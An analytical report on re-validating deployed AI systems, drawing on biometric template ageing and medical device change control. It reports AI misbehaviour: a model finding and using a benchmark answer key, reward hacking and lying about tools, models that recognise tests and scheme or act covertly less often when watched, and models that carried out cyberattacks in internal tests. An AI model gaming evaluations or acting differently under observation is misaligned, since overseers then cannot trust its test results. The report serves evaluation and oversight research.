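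These are times to repair, so detection was quicker. Users complained soon after the first change, and Anthropic spent part of the 34 days trying to make the setting clearer. Finding and confirming the cause of the deletion bug took more than a week, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like the usual ones. Anthropic's evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems, and the company says users' reports led it to the fixes. Users would have less reason to report a model that had become too willing to help with dangerous requests.

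None of the changes affected the API. A monitor that sent fixed prompts through the API every hour would have found nothing wrong, and so would one that used the product but started a new session each time. Monitoring has to use the product as customers do, including leaving a session idle and returning to it later. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, and release riskier changes gradually.

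Medicine has a longer tradition of monitoring products after sale. The IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), written by an international group of medical device regulators, recommends logging inputs, outputs, model versions and times, with automatic alerts when a performance measure crosses a threshold. It also notes that a generative model's answers vary even without drift, so the manufacturer has to establish the normal range of variation before calling a change drift. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest checking performance first, then whether the patients or the measurements have changed, and finally whether doctors have changed how they label cases.

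Neither document gives measured detection delays. Medical outcomes can take months to appear, and the AI system can change them. If a model flags a sepsis risk and doctors treat the patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert then looks like a false alarm. Rotalinti and colleagues list detecting drift reliably with few or late labels as an unsolved problem. Outside medicine, too, NIST (2026) reports repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review.

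### Conversations nobody can grade

Privacy limits what a monitor can detect. Levit and colleagues' labels can show that more people are writing legal documents, but a label such as "document creation" doesn't show whether a document is a threatening letter. The labels have to cover harm as well, and the software has to assign the harm label before the text becomes unavailable.

OpenAI can grade the conversations themselves, but its published rates exclude some of them, including temporary chats, and the excluded conversations probably differ from the rest. For example, someone who wants to hide a harmful request has a reason to use a temporary chat. If failures doubled only in temporary chats, the published rates would not change. A developer could grade these chats automatically and keep only the counts, if its privacy terms allow that.

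The organisation responsible for monitoring may not hold the data. IMDRF notes that a manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring its device but often depends on the hospital to collect the records. Similarly, when a company builds a product on another company's model, the model's developer may never see how the product's users were affected. Logs that leave out blocked answers or failed attempts make the rate look better than it is, as happened in the iris data.

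### Failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare for this kind of monitoring to find. Williams and colleagues calculate how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for their audit to find it reliably. They assume that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. With 700,000 conversations and up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, the threshold is 0.003%, or about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times on average, so it should occur at least ten times even in an unlucky sample. The assumption that the audit never overlooks ten examples is generous. The main evidence for it is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

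A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a filter that takes little compute selects 1% of turns, containing nine-tenths of the failures. If 10 in 100,000 turns are failures, the developer would find about 9 by grading 1,000 selected turns, but would need to grade about 90,000 random turns to find as many.

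This greatly reduces the work of grading, but failures still have to happen before monitoring can detect them. To detect a doubling of the failure rate from one to two in ten million turns, the developer would have to wait for about 90 million turns, even with a perfect filter. Monitoring comes too late for a harm that must not happen even once, so the developer needs evidence from tests designed to cause the failure before users do.

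## Decide when to re-evaluate

A full evaluation costs too much to repeat every day, so a developer has to choose when to run one. It can set dates in advance, wait for something to change, or do both. Governments face the same choice with biometric records, and they mostly set dates in advance.

### Renewal periods in biometrics

The United States and the United Kingdom issue ten-year passports to adults and five-year passports to children under 16. These periods fit the evidence on faces fairly well. The newer matcher in the Florida mugshot study stayed reliable for adults for about ten years, and wrongful rejections of children rose steeply when photos were around five years apart. But the fit is largely luck, because the United States introduced ten-year passports for adults in 1983, long before border gates compared faces automatically.

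Identity cards for US federal employees and contractors follow a standard called FIPS 201-3 (2022), under which a card lasts at most six years. An agency can reuse the holder's old fingerprints on the next card if that card will expire within 12 years of the day they were taken. Twelve years is the maximum life of two cards, which suggests that the limit was based on card life. According to the standard, error rates rise as templates age, but agencies decide whether to re-enrol holders sooner. Yoon and Jain's finding that adult fingerprints stay accurate for 12 years supports the limit, but they published it in 2015, two years after the previous edition had set the same limit.

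India's national identity system, Aadhaar, records only a photograph for children under five. Children give fingerprints and iris scans at five and must update them at fifteen. This ten-year gap is hard to justify, because the fingerprint scores of children under 13 fell by about half in seven years. Another update at around ten would follow their growth better, but it would bring more than 20 million extra children a year to enrolment centres.

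Researchers' recommendations can be just as loosely based on their measurements. Ganmati and colleagues suggest re-enrolling people every five to ten years when a smart card stores a compact face code. Their codes lose only about 2% of their bits per decade, and they don't calculate when that loss would cause rejections, so their results don't justify choosing ten years over twenty. They don't compare fixed dates with re-enrolling people whose templates have become unstable, but leave that for later work.

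AI developers have also chosen intervals for practical reasons. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because staff had used the time to draw out more of the model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. That was reasonable, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous capability. But the new interval is based only on how long a good evaluation takes, and it should also account for how quickly the old result could become wrong.

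### How long the safety margin will last

A developer can estimate the latest safe date from the safety margin. For a biometric score that falls in a straight line, the calculation was the margin divided by the slope. If a failure rate grows by a constant factor instead, the calculation uses logarithms:

time to the limit = ln(limit ÷ present rate) ÷ ln(growth factor)

Suppose a system fails in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, and its developer would withdraw it if that rose to 10. If the rate is multiplied by 1.5 each quarter, it rises to 3, 4.5, 6.8 and then 10.1, reaching the limit after about four quarters. But the growth factor is an estimate. If the factor could be as high as 2, the rate could reach the limit in 2.3 quarters, or about seven months.

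The developer should plan for seven months, because testing too early wastes one evaluation, but testing too late exposes users to a system the developer would have withdrawn. The developer also needs time to act, so if the evaluation takes six weeks and a repair takes another six, it has to start within four months.

The current rate is also uncertain, which can matter as much as its growth. The table assumes that the rate starts at the highest value consistent with the baseline and doubles every quarter.

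| Baseline | Failures found | Upper end of the 95% interval, per 100,000 | Time to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known exactly | | 2.0 | 7.0 months |
| 2,000,000 conversations | 40 | 2.7 | 5.6 months |
| 200,000 conversations | 4 | 5.1 | 2.9 months |

A larger baseline test therefore lets the developer wait longer before re-evaluating. With only four recorded failures, the six weeks of testing and six weeks of repairs would take almost all the available time, so the developer would have to start the next evaluation almost immediately.

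The formula assumes smooth growth, but AI systems usually change in steps. Lying about tools and calculator hacking both became about three times as common when OpenAI moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. A jump of that size would raise a rate from 2 to about 6, and a second would raise it well past 10. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Evaluators can therefore use the formula to decide how long to wait when no large change is known, but it doesn't make a new model safe to release untested.

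### The cost of testing and the cost of waiting

The safety margin gives a latest date, but testing earlier may be cheaper overall. Let *c* be the cost of one evaluation, *h* the harm from running for a month on an invalid result, and λ the average number of changes per month that invalidate a result. If the developer tests every *T* months and the changes arrive at random:

1. Testing costs *c*/*T* a month.
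2. The chance of an invalidating change between two tests is about λ*T*, as long as that number is small.
3. On average the change comes halfway through the interval, so the result is then invalid for *T*/2 months.
4. The harm is therefore about *h* · λ*T* · *T*/2 per interval, or *h*λ*T*/2 a month.
5. The total, *c*/*T* + *h*λ*T*/2, is lowest when the two parts are equal.

Setting them equal gives the best interval:

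*T* = √(2*c* ÷ (λ*h*))

Suppose an evaluation costs 1 unit, each month of relying on an invalid result costs 8 units, and a change invalidates the result once every four months on average (λ = 0.25). The best interval is then √(2 ÷ 2), or one month. Without the approximation in step 2, the best interval is 1.09 months, so the simple formula works well here. The exact calculation also gives the cost of other intervals.

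| Interval | Total cost per month |
|---|---|
| Half a month | 2.5 |
| 1 month | 1.9 |
| 2 months | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 5.5 |

Costs change slowly around the best interval. Testing every two months instead of every month adds only about 15% to the cost, but testing every six months doubles it. The square root also makes the best interval less sensitive to bad guesses. If the true harm is four times what the developer assumed, the best interval is half as long.

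This tolerance is useful because *h* is very hard to estimate. A shop could use its records to put a price on wrong refunds and lost customers, but no comparable records exist for the harm from helping someone with a biological weapon. If the developer enters a very large value for *h*, the formula may return an interval shorter than the evaluation takes. Regular testing then can't control the risk, and the developer has to test each change before anyone can use it.

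The value of λ is easier to find from release notes. DeepSeek made ten releases in nineteen months, or about 0.5 a month. If every release invalidated the old result, the best interval in the example would fall to three weeks. Many won't, so three weeks is a cautious figure.

The formula also assumes that an evaluation always detects when the old result has become invalid. If it detects this only half the time, some invalid results remain in use during the next interval, and the harm from waiting is larger than the table shows. In that case, the developer may gain more from improving the test than from running it more often.

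### Test at once after a logged change

Passport authorities need a fixed schedule because nobody can record the day a face becomes too old for its template. A developer usually knows when its system changes because it makes the changes. If it re-evaluates the system before releasing each change that would invalidate the last result, it runs one evaluation every four months and never relies on an invalid result. Its loss is then 0.25 a month, compared with 1.9 under the best fixed schedule.

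Some changes will not appear in the log. A supplier may update a model silently, users may find new uses, and somebody outside the company may build better scaffolding. If the log records four out of five invalidating changes, unlogged ones occur at a rate of 0.05 a month. The best interval between calendar tests is then √(2 ÷ (0.05 × 8)), or about 2.2 months. Together, tests after logged changes and calendar tests cost about 1.1 a month. Better logging therefore lets the developer run calendar tests less often.

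This assumes that the developer can tell which logged changes matter. If only one in five invalidates the old result, the developer has to test one change a month to catch one that matters every five months. The total cost rises to 1.9 a month and the saving disappears. A quick test of every change could recover most of the saving. If it costs a tenth of a full evaluation and catches every change that matters, the total is about 1.2 a month. If it misses some, scheduled evaluations will have to catch them.

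A trigger that requires an expensive evaluation can also discourage useful changes. For *AI Impermanence* (2025), Brecker, Lins and colleagues interviewed 26 people who build, assess or study AI systems. Some said that companies avoid retraining a system for fear of making it worse, and that the cost of reassessing the whole system deters them from using systems that learn continuously. Requiring a full evaluation before any change could also delay safety repairs. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within days of the sycophantic update. If it had tested the change for a month first, users would have been left with the faulty model during that time. For an urgent repair, a developer can return to a version it has already evaluated, or release the repair after a quick test and complete the full evaluation afterwards.

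Brecker and colleagues oppose fixed validity periods that ignore the particular system. Certificates under the EU's data protection law, for example, can last three years, with yearly checks, if the system does not change substantially. They object that a system can fail without changing. The accuracy of an Instacart model dropped from 93% to 61% in March 2020, as the pandemic changed how people shopped. A certificate that expired only when somebody changed the model would have stayed valid throughout. They want assessors to set each system's validity period by monitoring its inputs and surroundings as well as the system itself.

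Their example is a good argument against assuming that an unchanged system is still valid, but a weaker one against setting a latest date for re-evaluation. An operator that monitors badly will see no reason to test until a deadline forces it to. The researchers finished their interviews in November 2022, before general-purpose chatbots were widely used, so many of the interviewees' concerns come from systems that predict one quantity, such as demand for bread rolls. A chatbot's inputs are more varied, so it would be harder to decide when they have changed enough to shorten the period before re-evaluation.

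Scheduled re-evaluation matters more to outsiders than to the developer, because a customer can't re-test right after a change it never hears about. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine companies keep public release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them. A customer therefore has to count most of its supplier's changes as unlogged, which shortens the best interval between scheduled tests.

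### What developers and governments require

Nine of the 12 companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include the timing or frequency of evaluations in their policies. Three of these policies show how much the approaches differ. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still the newest version Anthropic listed on 2 December. The descriptions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are based on the versions METR compared, 2 and 3.0 respectively.

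Some governments also set requirements. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Policy or law | Interval | Triggers | Do changed users count? | Does changed scaffolding count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
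| Anthropic | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Public release of a significantly more capable model; finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks (analysis within 30 days) | Not as a separate trigger | Not as a separate trigger |
| OpenAI | None for a model already in use | New frontier models; agents that extend the frontier; updates with unexpectedly large gains; significant changes in how it deploys a model | Not listed | Yes, if new features make the old report inapplicable |
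| Google DeepMind | Regular tests, with no fixed period | Test results that approach a critical capability level | Not listed | Tests should use suitable scaffolding, but new scaffolding is not a listed trigger |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report every 6 months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Material changes in capabilities, use or integration; serious incidents | Yes, if material | Yes, if material |
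| California | Yearly review of the developer's framework; summaries of risks from internal use every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Not listed | Only if the developer treats it as a substantial modification |
| New York | Yearly review of the developer's framework | Much the same as California's | Not listed | Much the same as California's |

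A yearly review of a framework checks the developer's procedures, and a developer could complete it without testing any model. Anthropic's reports are closer to re-validation because they assess the overall risk of all its public models and some internal ones, but the policy doesn't require the company to repeat every earlier test.

The EU Code has the broadest triggers. A developer must update its report if it has reason to think that a change has undermined the case for the model's safety, including a change in how people use the model or in the systems built around it. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before release. However, a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities, and access to tools and other resources have not changed. For a model like Instacart's, re-evaluation would then depend on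 somebody noticing that the change in use was material.

Google DeepMind's approach is closest to calculating the re-evaluation interval from the safety margin. It sets the alert level for its tests far enough below the dangerous level that a model should not reach the latter before the next round. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert level. This works only if the company can predict how far capabilities will rise between rounds. Anthropic once required a similar buffer but reported in 2024 that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques.

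In the cost example, six months would be the best interval only if relying on an invalid result for a month cost a little more than half as much as an evaluation. If logged triggers already caught four out of five invalidating changes, six months would be best if that month cost about 1.4 times as much as an evaluation. A six-month schedule is therefore easier to defend if the developer also tests after every important change.

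A gap in Anthropic's policy could let the company weaken a safeguard and wait up to seven months before telling the public. When the company describes a safeguard in a risk report, it commits either to keep the safeguard as described or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so the longest delay would follow a change made the day after that date. The policy does ask the company to make a strong attempt to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

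In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company cited recent incidents, including some it had disclosed in June, in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The schedule ensured that Anthropic published a new rating, but the incidents were the reason the rating changed. A policy that required a re-evaluation after such incidents could have produced the new rating sooner.

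The same report disclosed that the filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. The filters were missing on one route to the models, so tests of the public product would not have revealed the gap. A change log has to cover every group that can reach a model, including contractors and staff.

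Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are for setting up oversight and don't determine how often anyone repeats an evaluation.

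### Three kinds of trigger

Words such as "material" and "substantial" leave a great deal to the developer. The European Commission has proposed a threshold based on the computing power used to modify a model, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that it applies mainly to further training. A new system prompt needs no training, so it could change a model's behaviour completely without using any of that allowance. They propose three triggers to replace the vague terms:

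- **Capability trigger:** a model's benchmark results shift by more than a set amount, its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or it gains a dangerous capability. The developer then has to carry out a full re-evaluation.
- **Drift trigger:** answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move by more than a set amount under an unchanged model name. The developer then has to update its documentation.
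- **Component trigger:** the developer changes the system prompt, a filter, document retrieval, routing, access to tools, the computing budget or the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). The developer then has to log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

If the developer of the hypothetical support assistant replaces its output filter, the component trigger requires a log entry. If the assistant's answers to fixed prompts then shift, the drift trigger requires new documentation. If its refusals on the safety tests also change significantly, the developer has to evaluate the whole system again. The required work grows with the evidence of a problem, so small changes need little of it.

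The capability trigger is partly circular, because someone has to run the benchmark and the safety tests to find out whether the results have shifted. The proposal needs a rule for when to run them. The component trigger could provide one if it required tests as well as disclosure after each logged change. This would be safer, because a developer that switched off a filter could otherwise satisfy the trigger just by logging the change.

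None of the three triggers responds to a change in how people use the system. The model will give the same answers to a fixed set of prompts however much people's questions have changed, and a coding assistant's customers can start asking for medical advice without any component changing. A fourth trigger could require a new evaluation when real use moves too far from the test set, especially towards uses with high failure rates. The alignment score from Microsoft's monitor would be one way to measure this shift, though a large change in inputs may not affect safety.

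Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and don't settle which behaviours should count. A threshold that is too low would trigger full evaluations after chance variation, and one that is too high would miss a loss that uses up the whole safety margin. The support assistant, for example, would pass its limit before reaching a trigger set at a rise of one percentage point. Each system's threshold should therefore be a share of its own safety margin.

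Developers could also train a model to do well on the tests that trigger re-evaluation while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders run secret tests, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. Their proposal works best for hosted models, where one company controls the deployment. When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of other organisations can modify it, and the original developer won't know when they do.

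### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have a procedure for deciding these questions before a change happens. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission for a modification that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain modifications along with the original device, in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this to devices that use AI. A plan has three parts:

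1. a description of the modifications that the manufacturer intends to make
2. a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with the results they must achieve
3. an assessment of the plan's benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

If a modification follows the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the agency again. The plan can cover a device that updates its model automatically. According to Healthcare Dive, the agency has approved plans through all three of its main routes to market, but every modification must stay within the device's intended use.

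A plan is better than an ordinary trigger because the manufacturer commits to the pass mark before it sees the result. A company that has already built an update and announced a release date has a reason to explain away a disappointing test. Under a plan, it has to accept the failure or return to the regulator.

US law also limits gradual decline. A manufacturer can get some devices approved by showing that they are equivalent to one already on the market. If that earlier device has a change plan, FDA requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent. An AI developer could likewise compare every update with the original baseline, so that small permitted losses can't use up the safety margin unnoticed.

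Here is a change plan for the support assistant, whose rate of harmful answers was 4 in 1,000 with a limit of 10.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Modifications covered | New wording in the system prompt; new or corrected help articles |
| Tests | 9,000 risky questions, with the same grader as the baseline, and a separate test for needless refusals |
| Pass mark | Upper end of the 95% interval below 7 harmful answers in 1,000; needless refusals up by less than one percentage point from the original baseline |
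| Release | To 5% of users for a week, then to everyone if monitoring finds no increase in failures |
| If it fails | Restore the previous version and record the result |
| Outside the plan | A new model, filter or tool; memory between conversations; a new group of customers |

Anything outside the plan requires a full evaluation. The pass mark of 7 uses only half of the safety margin, which leaves room for failures that the test misses.

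Change plans are harder to write for general-purpose AI. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that FDA recommends a limited number of specific modifications in each plan. That suits a scanner that will be retrained on images from a second type of machine, but a new chatbot model may behave differently in many ways that nobody listed beforehand. A chatbot also has no narrow intended use to limit what the plan covers. A developer could still write plans for routine changes to prompts, filters and documents, and save full evaluations for new models.

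A change plan covers only the changes its owner makes. The draft framework from IMDRF suggests that such plans could cover retraining a device on one hospital's data. It also lists a risk that no such plan can control, which is that another company may change a general-purpose model the device contains. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by pinning a snapshot of the model and asking for a contract term that requires notice of changes. If the supplier offers neither, the manufacturer needs to re-evaluate the device at short, regular intervals, because it may not learn of a change any other way.

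## Run the new evaluation and replace the old baseline

When a new evaluation is due, because of either a date or a trigger, the developer must decide how much of the old test to keep and whether the new result should replace the old baseline. A careless replacement can do more damage than an outdated baseline, because the developer will judge every later result against the replacement. Operators of biometric systems face the same decision when they renew a template, and researchers have tested several ways to renew one.

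### How biometric systems renew templates

The most careful method is supervised re-enrolment, in which staff check the person's identity and take a new sample, but this is slow and expensive. Automatic update avoids the visit by updating the person's record with samples that the system accepts in normal use. It usually needs a second, stricter threshold. For example, a system that accepts samples scoring above 0.60 might add them to the record only if they score above 0.75. A system can also keep several templates for each person, so that one outdated or poor template matters less.

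Face ID, which unlocks iPhones, combines automatic update with several templates, as Apple's *Facial matching security* explains. The phone keeps the data from enrolment and may add a new representation of the face after a successful match. If the face narrowly fails to match and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds that representation too. The passcode is independent evidence of who is holding the phone. The phone discards these additions after a limited number of matches.

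### What goes wrong with automatic update

An automatic system learns most from samples that differ from the template, but those are also the most likely to come from somebody else. *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (Orrù, Marcialis and Roli, 2019) describes how this goes wrong in a face system, which first adds photographs very like the originals, then ones with unusual expressions or lighting, and eventually other people's faces.

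To fix this, they kept a small, fixed number of templates per person, choosing the ones most similar to each other. Almost no impostors got in, and the system made fewer errors than one that never updated. When the researchers deliberately kept the most varied templates, many impostors got in. But they had divided each person's photographs into batches at random, so the experiment tests changes in expression and lighting better than it tests ageing.

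A stricter threshold doesn't remove the problem. Marcialis, Rattani and Roli (2008), in *Biometric Template Update*, warn that wrong updates happen at any threshold and can quickly make a system less accurate. Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2013), in *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems*, measured the trade-off using samples of 51 people typing the same password over eight sessions. Other people's typing served as the impostor samples, which made up between 30% and 80% of the attempts. With a strict update threshold, the system learned from about 0.1% of the impostor samples but failed to learn from more than 84% of the genuine ones. With a permissive threshold, it failed to learn from fewer than 26% of the genuine samples. It also learned from under 10% of the impostor samples when these made up no more than half of the attempts, but that share grew from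 session to session when they made up more than half.

The permissive system made fewer errors than the strict one, even with 80% impostors. Typing changes so quickly that missing genuine updates did more harm than learning from a few wrong ones. But these impostors weren't trying to imitate anyone. Giot and colleagues also describe an attack by Wang and co-authors in which artificial typing starts close to the user's and moves in small steps towards a target the attacker has chosen. Each step is close enough to the last for the system to accept it and update the template. The attack raised the equal error rates of several systems from 9.9–18.9% to 19.1–63.6%. These systems learned from every sample they accepted, so one with a stricter update rule should resist better.

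Tabassi and colleagues advise against automatic update or replacement unless operators have thoroughly considered the security risks. By default, they want a trained operator present to check for contact lenses, artificial fingerprints and masks. If an unattended system accepts an impostor once, it may store the impostor's features and keep accepting that person.

Biometric operators are advised to record when they collected each sample and when it expires. A system that searches for visa fraud should keep and search every sample, because the most recent photograph may be a bad one. A new AI baseline may also be bad if it comes from a single run, because a filter may have been misconfigured during that run.

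### Why the order of samples matters

The order of the samples can greatly change the results of a test of automatic template update. *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2012) explains that if all the genuine samples come first, the template already fits its owner well when the first impostor sample arrives, whereas if the impostor samples come first, the template may already be corrupted when the owner returns. A random mixture is more realistic, but each person's samples should stay in date order if the trait ages.

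Averaging results across sessions can also hide a decline in performance. Suppose the equal error rate is 10%, 14%, 18% and 22% in four successive sessions. Reported separately, the rates show that errors have more than doubled. A running average ends at 16%, which makes the increase look half as large, and a single average for all four sessions hides it. The researchers found this with real typing data, where the same scores could make a system look as if it was failing or working fairly well, depending on how they were averaged. A developer who reports a yearly average of quarterly safety results hides a decline in the same way.

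### A procedure for replacing an AI baseline

The biometric evidence suggests keeping some of the original record, adding new material under supervision, and never overwriting the old version. For an AI evaluation, the steps are:

1. Keep a fixed core of old test items that covers every kind of harm, with the same wording, settings and grading.
2. Add items from recent use.
3. Run the complete old set and the new items on the same snapshot with the same grader. If the old snapshot is still available, run both sets on it as well, which adds an anchor run.
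4. Use these results to link the old and new scales.
5. Have a named person approve the new baseline.
6. Archive the old baseline with its items, outputs, grader and dates.

Linking the scales shows how much of a change comes from the new items. Suppose an old set of 1,000 items gave 93.4% safe answers last time. The developer keeps 600 of them as the core, retires 400 and writes 400 replacements. The current snapshot then gives these results:

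| Items | Safe answers | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 core items | 552 (92%) | Included | Included |
| 400 retired items | 376 (94%) | Included | |
| 400 new items | 340 (85%) | | Included |
| **Total** | | **928 of 1,000 (92.8%)** | **892 of 1,000 (89.2%)** |

The published score fell by 4.2 points, from 93.4% to 89.2%, but 3.6 of those points come from the change of items, because the same snapshot scores 3.6 points lower on the new set than on the old one. The other 0.6 points come from the system and could easily be chance. If the next version scores 88.0% on the new set, that corresponds to about 91.6% on the old one.

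This conversion is approximate. The gap must shrink for very safe systems, because a system that answered everything safely would score 100% on both sets. With only 400 items replaced, the 3.6-point gap also has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. If the developer replaces items four times and converts through every version, the margin grows to about 3.4 points. Scores on the core need no conversion, so the developer should report them separately every time.

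As with a new harness, explaining why the score fell doesn't make it acceptable. If the minimum is 90% and the new items represent current use better, 89.2% is too low. New items for a use that the old test never covered need their own baseline.

The person who approves the new baseline does the same job as the trained operator at biometric re-enrolment. They should check that the filters were on, that no results are missing and that no category of harm got much worse while the total stayed steady. They should also write down the reason for accepting any loss. Somebody responsible for the release date is a poor choice for this role.

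### Items that have leaked or become too easy

A test item leaks when it, or its answer, gets into a model's training data. A model can also find the answer during the test. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking training data for leaks wouldn't catch this. The evaluator also has to keep answer keys off any website the model can reach.

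A leaked capability item usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution. A leaked safety item is more dangerous, because the model may have learned to refuse that exact request but still help with similar ones. To test for leaks, an evaluator can reword each suspect item without changing what it requests. If the model does much better on the originals than on the reworded versions, the originals have probably leaked.

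The evaluator should then remove leaked items from both the old and new results. Suppose 60 of the 600 core items have leaked, and the next version answers all 60 safely but only 486 of the other 540. Its score on the whole core is 91%, one point below the earlier version's 92%. On the 540 items that haven't leaked, it scores 90%. If the earlier version also scored 92% on those items, the real fall is two points.

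Running a test through a provider's API also exposes its items to the provider. An evaluator can hold back a third of the core and run it only once a year. If the system does clearly better on the regularly used items, those items may have leaked.

When every new model solves an item in a capability test, that item no longer measures progress, and the evaluator should add harder ones. In a safety test, a harmful request that every model refuses is still useful, because it will reveal when somebody has switched off a filter. The evaluator should keep a sample of these requests and report them separately from the harder items.

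### How a moving baseline hides a decline

Suppose a developer's rule allows a new version to score up to 2 points below the last one. This margin allows for chance, which can move the difference between two results by about 2 points when each test uses 1,000 fresh items and the score is around 95%. Suppose also that the system really loses 1.5 points every quarter.

| Quarter | Score | Fall since last quarter | Alarm | Fall since original | Alarm |
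|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95.0 | | | | |
| 1 | 93.5 | 1.5 | No | 1.5 | No |
| 2 | 92.0 | 1.5 | No | 3.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 90.5 | 1.5 | No | 4.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 89.0 | 1.5 | No | 6.0 | Yes |
| 8 | 83.0 | 1.5 | No | 12.0 | Yes |

After two years the score has fallen from 95 to 83, and the rule has never raised an alarm. Unsafe answers have more than tripled, from 5% to 17%. Comparing each score with the original baseline would have raised an alarm in the second quarter. The attack on typing templates exploits the same weakness, since each step differs only slightly from the one before.

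The table leaves out random variation in measured scores. With that variation, the first rule would probably raise an alarm at some point in the two years. But the developer would then compare the next result with an unusually low score, so the system would seem to have recovered.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this kind of decline, known as bio-creep in the drug development literature. In the paper's simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under simple approval rules, including one that compared each update with the version currently in use and another that compared it with the original.

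Comparing each update only with the original is therefore not enough. If updates raise a safety score from 95 to 98, a later version could fall to 93 without breaking a 2-point rule based on the original, although users would see a 5-point drop. Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass. If each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Feng and colleagues designed rules that limit such errors across a series of updates. In simulations, these rules greatly reduced the decline and still approved most real improvements, but the simulations assumed that the patients and the data source never changed.

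A developer should compare each new version with the original baseline, the best version approved so far and the last version. Some drops in the safety score will be deliberate. For example, a developer might accept slightly more risky answers to stop a model from refusing harmless medical questions. The person who approves the baseline can allow this, but the original score should stay in the record so that whoever considers the next exception can see the total drop.

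### When a model recognises the test

Even a test with a fixed core and a fixed baseline can become less informative if models get better at recognising it. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference that matters as:

evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in realistic conditions

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer's limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of realistic cases, so it passes the test but is far over the limit in use. This gap could also grow without re-validation detecting it. If the rate in use rises from 7% to 15% while the rate in tests stays at 5%, repeating the test will show no change.

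The evaluator has to report results from tests and realistic conditions separately, because averaging them together can hide differences between models, however many runs are included. Suppose one model misbehaves in every test and never in realistic conditions, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If half the runs are tests and half are realistic, both models have an average misbehaviour rate of 50%.

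There is good evidence that models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read 746 transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones. As with GPT-5.2, the models were asked directly, and they may notice tests less often when they aren't.

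In work that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model recognised it was being tested. It found them on about 26% of problems in a public coding test and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. These signs don't prove that the model behaved differently, but experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research give stronger evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning. Training against scheming had also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement in their test scores may have come from recognising the tests.

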